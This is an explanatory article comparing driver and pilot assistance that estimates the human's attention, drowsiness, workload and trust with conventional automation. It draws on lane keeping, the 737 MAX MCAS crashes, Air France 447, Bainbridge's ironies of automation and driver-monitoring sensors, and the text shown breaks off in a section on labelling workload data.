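# Pilot and driver assistance that takes the human's state into account, compared with conventional automation

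## What assistance systems do and what it means to treat the person as a disturbance

An assistance system is a machine function that supports or partly replaces a pilot or driver who keeps some of the task or the responsibility. Some only warn, others briefly steer or brake, and a few fly or drive for long stretches. Most are conventional automation, which bases its decisions on the vehicle, its surroundings and the positions of the controls. State-aware assistance also keeps a running estimate of the human state, meaning the person's current attention, alertness, workload, trust, intention or capacity to act, and uses it to adjust what the machine does.

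When an aircraft's crew select an altitude and a heading, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to remove any difference between those targets and the measured values. The pilots still choose the targets, watch the instruments and take over when something goes wrong. Lane keeping assistance in a car does a narrower job, using a camera to find the lane markings and correcting the steering when the car drifts towards one. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane keeping in cars already on the market, distinguishes two methods. Angle control sets the steering angle directly, while torque control adds a turning force through the power steering. Many manufacturers cap that force so that a sudden movement of the wheel does not startle the driver. With a low cap, the system assists the driver without overriding him or her, but it may fail to hold the lane on roads that require large or rapid corrections.

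### Who is driving at each level

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines Levels 0 to 5. Only Levels 0 to 3 matter where a person still has part of the job. At Level 0, the person does all the driving, although the car may warn or briefly intervene. At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed, as with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead. At Level 2, partial automation, the car controls both while the driver supervises continuously. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set limits and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request.

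SAE does not count lane keeping assistance or automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because they act for a moment and do not take over any part of driving on a sustained basis. A function that continuously steers along the middle of the lane does count, as Level 1 or as half of Level 2. The levels describe the role that a design expects of the person, regardless of what the person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control engaged still has the role of driver.

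The level of automation therefore does not indicate whether anyone is watching. Driver monitoring systems are meant to provide that information, usually with an infrared camera and software that judges gaze, eyelids and head position. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) sets out what such a system must establish at each level. Up to Level 2, the driver is responsible for the driving, and the system should check them continuously. At Level 3, the system has to judge whether a person who may legitimately be watching a film could take over now or in the near future.

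### Three ways to put a person into the equation

Engineers describe a vehicle under joint control with a loop that repeats many times a second:

next vehicle state = f(vehicle state, machine action, human action, outside disturbance)

or, in symbols, x(t+1) = f(x(t), m(t), a(t), d(t)). For lane keeping, x contains the car's position in the lane, its heading and its speed; m is the torque from the power steering and a is the torque from the driver's hands. The last term, d, covers whatever nobody in the car chose. In the lane-keeping model of *Control Density Function for Robust Safety and Convergence* (2024), d consists of a sideways force from wind gusts or a banked road and a turning moment from gusts or hydroplaning. The function f is physics, and it stays the same whoever sits at the wheel. Designs differ in what they assume about a.

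The simplest assumption is that the person's actions are part of the disturbance. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives the standard model, in which the next state depends on the present state, the machine's action and an unknown disturbance within known bounds. This model has no separate term for a person, so a designer who applies it to a car with a driver has to count the driver's steering as part of the disturbance. The designer lists the states that count as failure, sets the bounds, and computes the safe set, which contains every state from which some machine policy avoids failure under any disturbance within the bounds. While the vehicle moves, a filter allows each planned action only if the vehicle would stay in the safe set under the worst-case disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes a safety manoeuvre.

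*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) applies this to an automated car overtaking a human driver. The automated car fails if it comes within 5.5 metres lengthwise and 2 metres sideways of the other car, or if it leaves the road. The human driver in this example receives no assistance, but the mathematics would be the same for a person in the driver's seat of the automated car.

Treating the person as a bounded disturbance requires no psychological model, and the safety guarantee holds as long as the person's actions stay within the assumed bounds. The drawback is that the controller can be too cautious. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) calls modeling the human as an adversary "typically prohibitively conservative", since a controller that must stay safe under every possible swerve will brake for swerves that almost no one makes. Narrower bounds would reduce this caution,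 but the designer has to choose them in advance and may choose wrongly.

However, some human input really is a disturbance. *A Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observer for Steer-by-Wire Systems* (Beving, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) studies steering without a mechanical link between wheel and tyres. When such a car crosses cobblestones, the driver's arms unintentionally add mass, stiffness and damping to the shaking steering wheel. Deliberate steering happens below 2 hertz, so the design treats faster torque as unwanted. An observer estimates the driver's torque from the motor's angle, speed and torque, a filter isolates the fast part, and the controller cancels it. In simulation, the estimate lagged by about 14 milliseconds, but the design has not yet been tested on a real road. Filtering by frequency works here because the unintended torque is faster than deliberate steering. It would not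 separate a deliberate lane change from the slow drift of a driver who is falling asleep, since both are below 2 hertz.

A second assumption includes the person's response but treats it as standard: a(t) = g(x(t − τ)). The person sees the situation and, after a fixed delay τ, makes the correct response g. The delay determines when a warning must sound. If a designer allows 1.5 seconds for the driver to react, a car moving at 30 metres per second will travel 45 metres before braking begins, but if the driver needs 3 seconds, it will travel 90 metres.

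The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System of the F-16 fighter also relies on a standard pilot, though for a different purpose. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) explains that the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, but only after the point at which any human pilot would have acted. Its requirements rank avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014, which shows how much conventional automation can achieve when the correct action is obvious and the system can safely wait until the last moment. It does not need to determine whether the pilot has lost consciousness or misread the terrain, because the manoeuvre is the same in either case. Accidents happen when the person does not respond as assumed and no such last-moment remedy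 exists.

The third design treats the person as an agent with a hidden state h. What the person does now depends on h as well as on the road, and h itself changes over time, partly because of the machine. A warning can bring a driver's eyes back to the road. An hour of faultless automatic steering can draw them away. The loop therefore gains a second line:

next human state = g(human state, vehicle state, machine action), with some randomness

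No sensor measures the human's state h directly, so the system maintains a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible states, and updates it as evidence arrives. The weak point is the model that connects h to behaviour. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, point out that human actions often fit no known distribution, and a confident estimate from a bad model can be worse than no estimate.

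Designers can also combine a belief about how the person will act with bounds on what the person could do. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), the controller narrows the range of human actions it guards against while the person behaves as the model predicts, and widens it towards everything physically possible when the person stops doing so. This keeps much of the protection of the worst-case method, with less braking for improbable swerves.

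### When a push carries information

In robotics, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while a person stands beside it. When the person pushes the arm down, a conventional controller yields and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues argue that people usually push because the robot is doing the task wrongly, so the push is evidence about what they want, which the controller discards by treating it as a disturbance.

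They formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when the relevant state is hidden. The hidden quantity is θ, the weight that the person gives to each aspect of the task, such as keeping the cup low or upright. After each push the robot revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(push | robot state, robot action, θ) × old belief in θ

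The robot's model gives higher probability to pushes that improve the task by the person's own standards, so a given push is more likely under some values of θ than others. Treating the push as a random disturbance means assigning it the same probability under every θ. That probability then cancels out of the rule, and the belief does not change however often the person pushes. In exact terms, treating the human as a disturbance means that the person's action moves the machine without changing its estimate of the person.

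Ten people tried both versions on a seven-joint arm that tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They used significantly less force and interaction time with the learning version, and rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 1.70 for the conventional controller. They did not find it more predictable. Because the learning version treats every push as intentional, a person who accidentally tilts the cup while lowering it may teach the robot to tilt cups. In a second study with twelve people, a rule that learned only from the feature that had changed most reduced such mistakes, but it did worse on the cup's height when height was the only thing wrong.

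The sample was small and almost entirely technical. The set-up is a larger obstacle to applying the result to cars and aircraft. The experimenters showed participants the correct path beforehand and told them to correct the robot towards it, so the person was always right about the goal. In a car, a pull on the wheel may be a correction, a startled overreaction or the weight of a sleeping driver's arm. Every such pull carries information, but it may be about the driver's condition rather than the driver's wishes.

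### Inagaki's case for knowing the operator

*Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) made the corresponding argument for cars more than a decade earlier. Inagaki notes that a pre-crash safety system brakes once it detects that the driver is late in braking, when some of the available distance has already gone. A system that could predict the delay could brake earlier and more effectively. Inagaki thinks such prediction is possible because braking is the last stage of a process of perceiving, deciding and acting, and problems in the earlier stages are often visible. He cites a 1979 accident study in which investigators traced 41.4% of crashes to definite recognition errors and 28.6% to definite decision errors.

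One of his examples shows how the estimate changes the machine's action. A driver wants to overtake and keeps glancing at the side mirror, waiting for a gap. From the glances, the system infers that the driver intends to change lanes and is not paying full attention to the car ahead. It arms the emergency brake but does not apply it yet. If the car ahead then slows sharply, the system can brake at once without waiting for the driver to respond. If nothing happens before the lane change is complete, the system returns to standby. Conventional automation would detect the same road and the same closing distance whether or not the driver was watching the car ahead.

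The usual objection is that the driver bears the responsibility and should therefore hold the authority. Inagaki thinks that letting a machine act when the person is unable to raises no serious concern, but that letting it stop a person from doing what he or she wants is controversial. He adds that the people who most need help are the least able to ask for it, and that a rule suited to a highly trained airline pilot may not suit an ordinary driver. His driving cases illustrate a design but do not measure its effect on accidents. He also concedes that no universal sensing method exists, since the signs of strain differ between drivers.

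### Which human states matter

Halin and colleagues organise the driver-monitoring literature around drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotions and being under the influence of substances. Decisions about when to help or hand over control also depend on trust, intention and whether the person can respond at all.

| Human state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attention | A driver reads a message while the car ahead slows down. |
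| Alertness | A driver's eyelids begin to droop on an empty motorway at night. |
| Workload: how much mental capacity the current tasks take up | A pilot deals with an engine warning, a radio call and a landing checklist at once. |
| Trust: the belief that the automation will perform | A driver assumes that cruise control will cope with any braking ahead. |
| Intention | A truck driver checks the side mirror again and again before pulling out. |
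| Capacity to act | A pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn. |

These states overlap but are not interchangeable. A driver who is working out a problem from the office may look straight ahead and take in very little, so a system that tracked only gaze would miss that workload has displaced attention. Trust also differs from reliance, which means leaving the task to the automation. The driver in the table trusts the cruise control. Moving both feet away from the pedals is reliance, which a sensor in the seat can detect. An overloaded pilot may rely on an autopilot he or she does not much trust because there is no time to fly by hand.

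Most of these states are temporary. An intention may last seconds and drowsiness may last hours, but a preference for long following distances, for example, can persist for years. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) similarly divides the internal states of surrounding drivers into a trait (aggressive or conservative) and an intention (to yield or not). Trust can be temporary or lasting. Hobbs and Li distinguish between trust that depends on the present situation, trust learned through experience with a system, and a general disposition to trust rooted in culture or personality.

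The difference affects how a system should combine evidence. Losey and colleagues hold θ constant during a task, so every push adds to the evidence about it. Evidence about alertness becomes outdated, and a system that kept averaging it would still rate a driver as alert after four hours on the road. If a car mistook a tired driver's late braking for a preference, it would learn to brake late when the driver needed it to brake earlier.

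### The loop, step by step

State-aware assistance has five steps: measure, estimate, decide, act and observe the reaction. In a Level 2 car whose driver has looked away from the road, for example, the camera measures gaze and eyelid movement. The software estimates how likely it is that the driver is distracted, drowsy or only checking a mirror. It then decides whether that estimate and the traffic ahead justify an intervention, and acts by sounding a warning or slowing the car. In Inagaki's layered scheme, the system first supports the driver's own perception, then gives a warning if something departs from normal, and takes automatic control if the departure continues or time runs short.

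The fifth step distinguishes this loop from a system that only uses a camera to trigger warnings. If the driver's eyes return to the road after the alert, distraction is the more likely explanation. If they don't, the driver may be asleep or ill, and there is reason to stop relying on warnings. The system's own actions can also hide signs of the driver's condition. Halin and colleagues note that speed is no longer a usable sign once cruise control is regulating it. Lane position is likewise uninformative under automatic steering, because the car may stay in its lane while the driver sleeps.

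## How conventional automation represents the pilot or driver, and where that fails

Designers of conventional automation still have to assume something about what the person will do. They may assume that the controller can safely correct the person's input, that the person will respond properly within a few seconds, that a crew can fly the aircraft whenever the autopilot disengages, or that a supervisor is watching. These assumptions hold most of the time. Problems arise when one is wrong and the machine has no way to detect it.

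### Steering as something to correct

*Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an automated car can recover from a person's steering. The software draws several possible paths through a junction from the road layout alone. Ten times a second, it picks the path with the lowest expected penalty over the next 2.5 seconds. The penalty rises with the car's distance from the path, errors in heading and speed, and the amount of steering and acceleration. Constraints keep the car clear of other vehicles and the road edge.

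Solving this problem on board would take too long, so two neural networks trained in advance approximate the solution. One scores the paths. The other, π, drives the car by computing the steering and acceleration command u(t) = π(s(t)). The input s contains the car's motion, the nearby vehicles and the deviation from the path, but no information about the human driver.

Guan and colleagues count an autonomous car's recovery from a person's steering as robustness to "human disturbance". They tested a real car at a real junction, with simulated traffic to comply with the law. During a left turn, a person intervened twice and each time switched the car back to autonomous mode. At 10 seconds, as the car entered the junction, the person turned the wheel 100 degrees to the left. The system then immediately steered right to correct the heading. At 16 seconds, partway through the turn, the person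 brought the wheel back from 90 degrees to zero. The system then turned it 240 degrees to the left and completed the turn.

The system never turned the wheel against the person's hands, since it corrected the car's course only after regaining control. The correction was also right in this case, because the experimenters steered only to see what would happen. But a driver might have straightened the wheel at 16 seconds to avoid a cyclist. If the sensors had detected the cyclist, she would be part of s and the constraints would keep the car away from her. If they had missed her, s would be the same as if the driver had knocked the wheel by accident. Since the command depends only on s, the system would respond as it would to an accident and turn the wheel 240 degrees to the left, towards the cyclist.

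The design ignores the person's steering even when the sensors have missed something, which is when that steering is most valuable. A system that treated the intervention as evidence of a sensor miss could slow down before resuming the turn, but it would also slow down for accidental knocks.

### The pilot who always responds in time

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on an assumed response from the crew. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the original version worked:

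1. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack. A high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.
2. If the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, and the reading exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
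4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A pilot who trims the nose up right after an automatic nose-down movement probably thinks the movement was wrong. Each further correction is more evidence of a faulty sensor. MCAS did not use this evidence, and repeated the nose-down command five seconds after each correction.

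In October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from the left sensor triggered MCAS on three flights, two of which crashed.

| Flight | Left sensor reading too high by | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | about 20° | Countered several inputs, noticed the automatic trimming and cut off the electric trim. They switched it on again, the problem returned, and they cut it off for the rest of the flight. |
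| Lion Air 610 | about 20° | Countered more than 20 inputs in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | about 59° | Countered two inputs, the first only partly, then apparently cut off the electric trim with the nose still too low. They seem to have restored it shortly before impact, and MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died. |

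On all three flights, the crews had to deal with more than the trim. The same false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the left-hand airspeed and altitude disagree with the right-hand values, which triggered two more alerts. The Ethiopian crew also received a Master Caution alert. The correct response was the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but most of what the pilots saw and felt pointed to other problems.

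Boeing told the NTSB that it had based its safety assessment on assumptions from guidance by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and carry out the emergency procedures they had memorised.

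Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and watch the nose drop. But Boeing produced the movement directly, without feeding MCAS a false angle of attack, so the simulator gave none of the other alerts that a false reading would have triggered. The test therefore showed how pilots respond when a runaway stabiliser is the only thing wrong.

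Boeing then classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The class determines how rare a failure has to be. Under the FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, which replaced the version Boeing used, a major failure must be remote, a hazardous one extremely remote and a catastrophic one extremely improbable. The guidance counts a failure as hazardous if the crew's workload is so excessive that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely. The approval of conventional automation therefore takes the human's state into account, but only through a judgement that engineers make before the aircraft enters service.

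The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. None of the crews on the three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB (2019) stressed in a press release that its report did not analyse the actions of the pilots who died. It left that analysis to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

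### Where the four seconds come from

On the Ethiopian flight, the captain's response differed from the assumed one in both delay and action. The first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and he began to counter it about three seconds after it stopped, roughly 12 seconds after it began. He re-trimmed, as Boeing had assumed a pilot would, but MCAS acted again five seconds later. To end the problem, he would have had to diagnose it, which takes longer than a reflex.

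The NTSB report quotes FAA guidance that describes the expected response as "immediate action" but gives no time for it. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, gives the usual figures in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). FAA guidance for test flights allows one second for the pilot to recognise a failure and one to three seconds to react. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, manufacturers seem to have turned this guidance into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

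The panel objected that a test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no failure. It could find no studies that supported the figures. FAA studies of general aviation pilots had recorded delays of many seconds, and sometimes minutes. A NASA study of working airline pilots, which is more relevant to airline crews, found recognition and reaction times substantially longer than the guidance allows, even for events the pilots expected. Yet a manufacturer has to justify the recognition time it assumes only if that time is shorter than one second.

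In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB said that manufacturers should reassess the 737 MAX and all other US-certified airliners, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off, and change designs, procedures or training where needed. It also recommended that the FAA inform foreign regulators, develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it recommended that the FAA set standards for tools that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then require those tools on aircraft.

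### Realistic response times in law and guidance

Congress responded in December 2020 with *Pilot training requirements* (49 U.S.C. 44743), which bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner type unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must take account of the scientific consensus on human factors. The rule covers passenger aircraft with 30 or more seats and their cargo versions.

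However, the prohibition begins only on the day after the FAA issues further regulations, which the law ties to an expert review of pilot-response assumptions. The only final rule listed in FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated on 15 September, is on cockpit voice recorders. The FAA published a broad proposal on certifying transport aircraft in June 2026 and extended the comment period in August. The requirement for realistic response times therefore does not seem to have taken effect, almost six years after Congress passed it.

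Since December 2022, a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code has required new airliner types to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their actions. Applications filed before 27 December 2020 are exempt. The requirement addresses the confusion of alerts on the MAX flights without measuring the pilots.

Guidance has changed more slowly. FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), on equipment that flight crews use, is still in force and lets a manufacturer assume that the crew is trained and qualified on it. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) notes that regulators want representative pilots in such tests but give no detailed criteria for choosing them. GAMA has filled part of the gap with its own advice on selecting pilots and a 2024 method for predicting crew errors, listed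 on its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page. EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, has acknowledged the same weakness, and FlightGlobal quotes its warning that a difference between assumed and observed crew responses "may invalidate the assumptions made in the safety assessment".

A realistic response time would still be fixed. Suppose tests showed that nine crews in ten responded correctly within 20 seconds. Allowing 20 seconds would be much safer than allowing four, but it would still be inadequate for the tenth crew, and nothing on board would identify that crew. The law requires a better estimate of how pilots in general respond, but doesn't require the aircraft to estimate how the pilots on board are coping.

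### Handing back control whatever the crew's condition

An autopilot usually disconnects when its inputs become unreliable, whether or not the crew is ready to take over. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on a rest break, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand.

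The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its final report (2012). The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, while the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

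The BEA attributed the accident to a chain of events that began with the blocked probes. The pilot's inputs destabilised an aircraft that had been flying normally, and neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. According to the NTSB's summary of the BEA's findings, the failure messages appeared one after another and did not allow the crew to diagnose the problem quickly or find the right procedure. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to accept as valid. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which may have made the correct action look like a mistake.

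The BEA also criticised the assumption designers make about such handovers, that a surprised crew will first stabilise the aircraft and then work out what has failed. A crew that has lost all understanding of the situation can do neither, so both safeguards fail together.

The BEA's report does not establish whether state-aware assistance would have saved the flight. When the autopilot disconnected, both co-pilots were awake and in their seats. A camera monitoring for drowsiness would have detected nothing wrong, and a system that checked their readiness beforehand might well have rated them fit to take over. A system could perhaps have inferred their later confusion from a pilot who kept pulling the nose up during a stall warning, then suppressed the minor messages and shown a single instruction to lower the nose. But the aircraft measured its angle of attack, so a conventional display could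 have given that instruction without estimating the crew's condition.

The autopilot on Flight 447 could not have carried on as before, because it had lost its airspeed data. A fallback mode that held the existing pitch and thrust for a while might have given the crew time to think. If it did this after every such failure, it would still be conventional automation. It would be state-aware only if it released control when there was evidence that a pilot had understood the situation. The accident is therefore good evidence against abrupt handovers, but weaker evidence that automation should estimate the crew's state of mind.

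### The supervisor who is supposed to be watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, explained why such handovers are difficult. Designers often automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are typically monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

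She drew on vigilance research, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator is therefore poorly suited to watching for rare faults. An automatic alarm can do this instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the operator cannot check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

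Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date understanding of the process, which operators develop by making decisions about it. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency, they don't have that time. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so operators need more skill than normal when they have had the least practice. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

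Bainbridge's paper makes an argument without measuring pilots or drivers, and the half-hour limit comes from laboratory tasks much simpler than flying. Still, the Air France 447 accident fits her argument closely. The crew had relied on an autopilot that almost never failed at altitude, and had to take over in a situation they had not practised. Drivers of partially automated cars have the same supervisory job, but no airline training.

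Her remedies were mostly better displays, regular practice and automation that fails in an obvious way. State-aware assistance adds a machine that monitors the supervisor's attention. Her question about alarms also applies to this machine, because someone has to notice when it is wrong.

### The case for conventional automation

A conventional system does the same thing whenever the vehicle and its surroundings are the same, so a pilot can learn what to expect from it. A state-aware system might behave differently on two identical approaches because it classified the pilot as tired on one of them, and the pilot might not know why. Pilots lose this advantage of conventional systems if nobody tells them how the system works, as with MCAS, which Boeing's manuals for pilots did not explain before the Lion Air accident.

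Conventional systems are also easier to test. Guan and colleagues repeated their left turn at seven levels of artificial sensor noise, with typical errors of up to 30 centimetres in other cars' positions and 8.4 degrees in their headings. The steering became more erratic at the higher levels, but the car remained stable. In 100 simulated runs, their system had no collisions, while a learning method without explicit safety constraints had 31. None of these tests required drowsy or distracted volunteers, whereas a state-aware version would need a wide enough variety of them to show that it recognised each condition.

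The approval process for aircraft favours conventional systems for a similar reason. Under FAA guidance, engineers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They can then estimate how often combinations of failures will occur, because the failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors can be measured. The probability of human error is harder to estimate. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for calculating it for a particular design, although the NTSB thought better methods had probably appeared since.

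A system that does not estimate the person's state avoids errors in estimating it. A monitor that judges once a second whether a driver is attentive, and is wrong only once in 10,000 judgements, would still make a mistake about once every three hours of driving. Some mistakes would cause needless warnings, which the driver may learn to ignore. Others would lead the system to withhold help that a conventional system would have given, because it had wrongly classified the driver as attentive.

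Many failures of conventional automation can be fixed by conventional means. The revised MCAS that the FAA approved in 2020 compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. Like the F-16's ground collision avoidance, it needs no information about the crew. Where a second sensor or a later intervention would solve the problem, modeling the pilot's mind adds complexity for little benefit.

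A conventional system still makes assumptions about the person's state. The assumption that a pilot will respond within four seconds, for example, is an estimate made years in advance and never updated. Its errors occur when a crew is surprised or overloaded, which is when the aircraft depends on them most. A continuously updated estimate could do better then, but only if sensors can detect the person's condition reliably and early enough to be useful.

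## Measuring attention, drowsiness and workload

Sensors in a car or cockpit record physical quantities, such as the angle of the steering wheel, the gap between the eyelids or the voltage on the scalp. Software must infer from these whether the person is attentive, drowsy or overloaded. Even an accurate reading can lead to a wrong conclusion, because the same reading often has several possible causes.

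### Hands and steering

The simplest check is whether the driver is holding the wheel. A torque sensor in the steering column measures the twist the driver's hands apply. On a straight road, hands resting lightly on the wheel may apply too little torque to register, while a weight hung from the rim may apply enough. A capacitive sensor in the rim detects touch, so it can recognise a light grip. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking, and a person can hold the wheel while reading a message or falling asleep.

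Steering patterns reveal more about alertness. An alert driver makes many tiny corrections, whereas a drowsy driver makes fewer, drifts, and then corrects with a large, fast movement. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, the first system in a production car, Volvo's Driver Alert, used a forward-facing camera to detect changes in lane position. Many later systems relied mainly on steering inputs, often combined with journey time and time of day. *In-Cabin Sensing Systeme* (2022), from the German motoring club ADAC, reports that the simplest drowsiness warnings are only timers. A timer that recommends a break after two hours is conventional automation, because it treats rested and exhausted drivers alike.

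Steering is a poor measure of the driver's state in towns, where drivers constantly adjust their steering for junctions and traffic, and when the car is steering itself. A Level 2 car therefore needs another way to measure the driver's state.

### Gaze, head position and eyelids

According to ADAC, distraction is much harder to detect than tiredness and requires sensors that observe the driver directly. The usual sensor is a camera with an infrared lamp, which works at night without dazzling anyone. Software locates the eyes, nose and mouth to calculate which way the head is facing. It can also find the direction of gaze by comparing the centre of the pupil with the lamp's reflection on the eye. Head position is easier to measure, but it misses a driver who looks down at a phone without lowering their head. Sunglasses that block infrared light can leave the system with head position alone.

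The software also needs a map of the cabin to convert a gaze angle into a location. On a dashboard 70 centimetres from the eyes, an error of 5 degrees shifts the estimated gaze point by about 6 centimetres. That can be enough for the software to confuse the bottom of the windscreen with the top of a display.

For drowsiness, the best-known camera measure is PERCLOS, the share of time that the eyes are mostly closed, usually defined as at least 80% closed:

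PERCLOS = time with the eyes at least 80% closed ÷ total time observed

PERCLOS is the percentage of time a driver's eyes are mostly closed, so 9 seconds of closure in a minute gives 15%. Averaging over a minute or more suits drowsiness, which usually builds up gradually, but it is too slow to detect a single microsleep. Three seconds with closed eyes can be enough for a crash at motorway speed, yet they raise a one-minute PERCLOS by only 5 percentage points. A monitor therefore needs a separate limit for individual long closures. It can also misclassify a downward glance as drooping eyelids, and it can miss a very sleepy driver whose eyes stay open.

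Even perfect gaze tracking would not establish that the driver understands the situation. A camera may record the same gaze from two drivers looking at a lorry that has stopped ahead, although one realises that it is stationary and the other assumes that the car will brake for it. Preoccupied drivers also tend to stare at the road more and check their mirrors less, so a monitor that scored only time spent looking ahead could rate them as more attentive than usual.

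### Sensors for pilots

A pilot's gaze moves between the instruments and the view outside, so an attentive pilot has no single correct place to look. Eye tracking can still show that a pilot has not checked the airspeed for 30 seconds during an approach, which is useful to know whatever the reason, but not whether a pilot who looked understood the reading. Researchers therefore also measure brain and heart activity, mostly to estimate workload.

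| Sensor | What it records | Usual sign of higher workload | Other causes of the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracker | Gaze, blinks and pupil size | Wider pupils | Dimmer light in the cockpit |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp produced by brain activity | Stronger slow waves of 4 to 8 hertz at the front of the head, weaker waves of 8 to 12 hertz at the back | Eye movements for the slow waves; visual activity for the weaker ones |
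| Electrocardiography (ECG) | Electrical activity of the heart | A faster heartbeat with less variation between beats | Fear, physical effort or high g-forces |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Infrared light that has passed through the outer layers of the brain | More oxygen-rich blood at the front of the brain | Changes in posture or in blood flow through the scalp |

The last method works because blood absorbs light differently when it carries oxygen. A device on the forehead shines light at two or more wavelengths and measures how much returns. For each wavelength λ:

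change in absorption = L(λ) × [a(λ) × change in oxygen-rich blood + b(λ) × change in oxygen-poor blood]

L is the distance the light travels through tissue, and a and b are known absorption values. Measurements at two wavelengths give two equations, which the software solves for the two changes in blood.

fNIRS relies on changes in blood flow, which occur several seconds after the brain becomes more active, so it is more suitable for tracking workload through an approach than for catching a brief lapse in attention. EEG responds within a fraction of a second, but its voltages are tiny, and a clenched jaw or a loose electrode can obscure them. Heart measures are more practical to collect in an aircraft, but a hard turn may affect them as much as a difficult decision does.

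### Establishing who was really drowsy or overloaded

To calculate a detector's accuracy, researchers need a separate measure of the person's state. For workload, they often make the task harder, for example by adding radio calls to a simulated approach, and label that period "high workload". But an experienced pilot may find the harder version easy. A detector can also learn to recognise a side effect of the harder task, such as talking, instead of workload.

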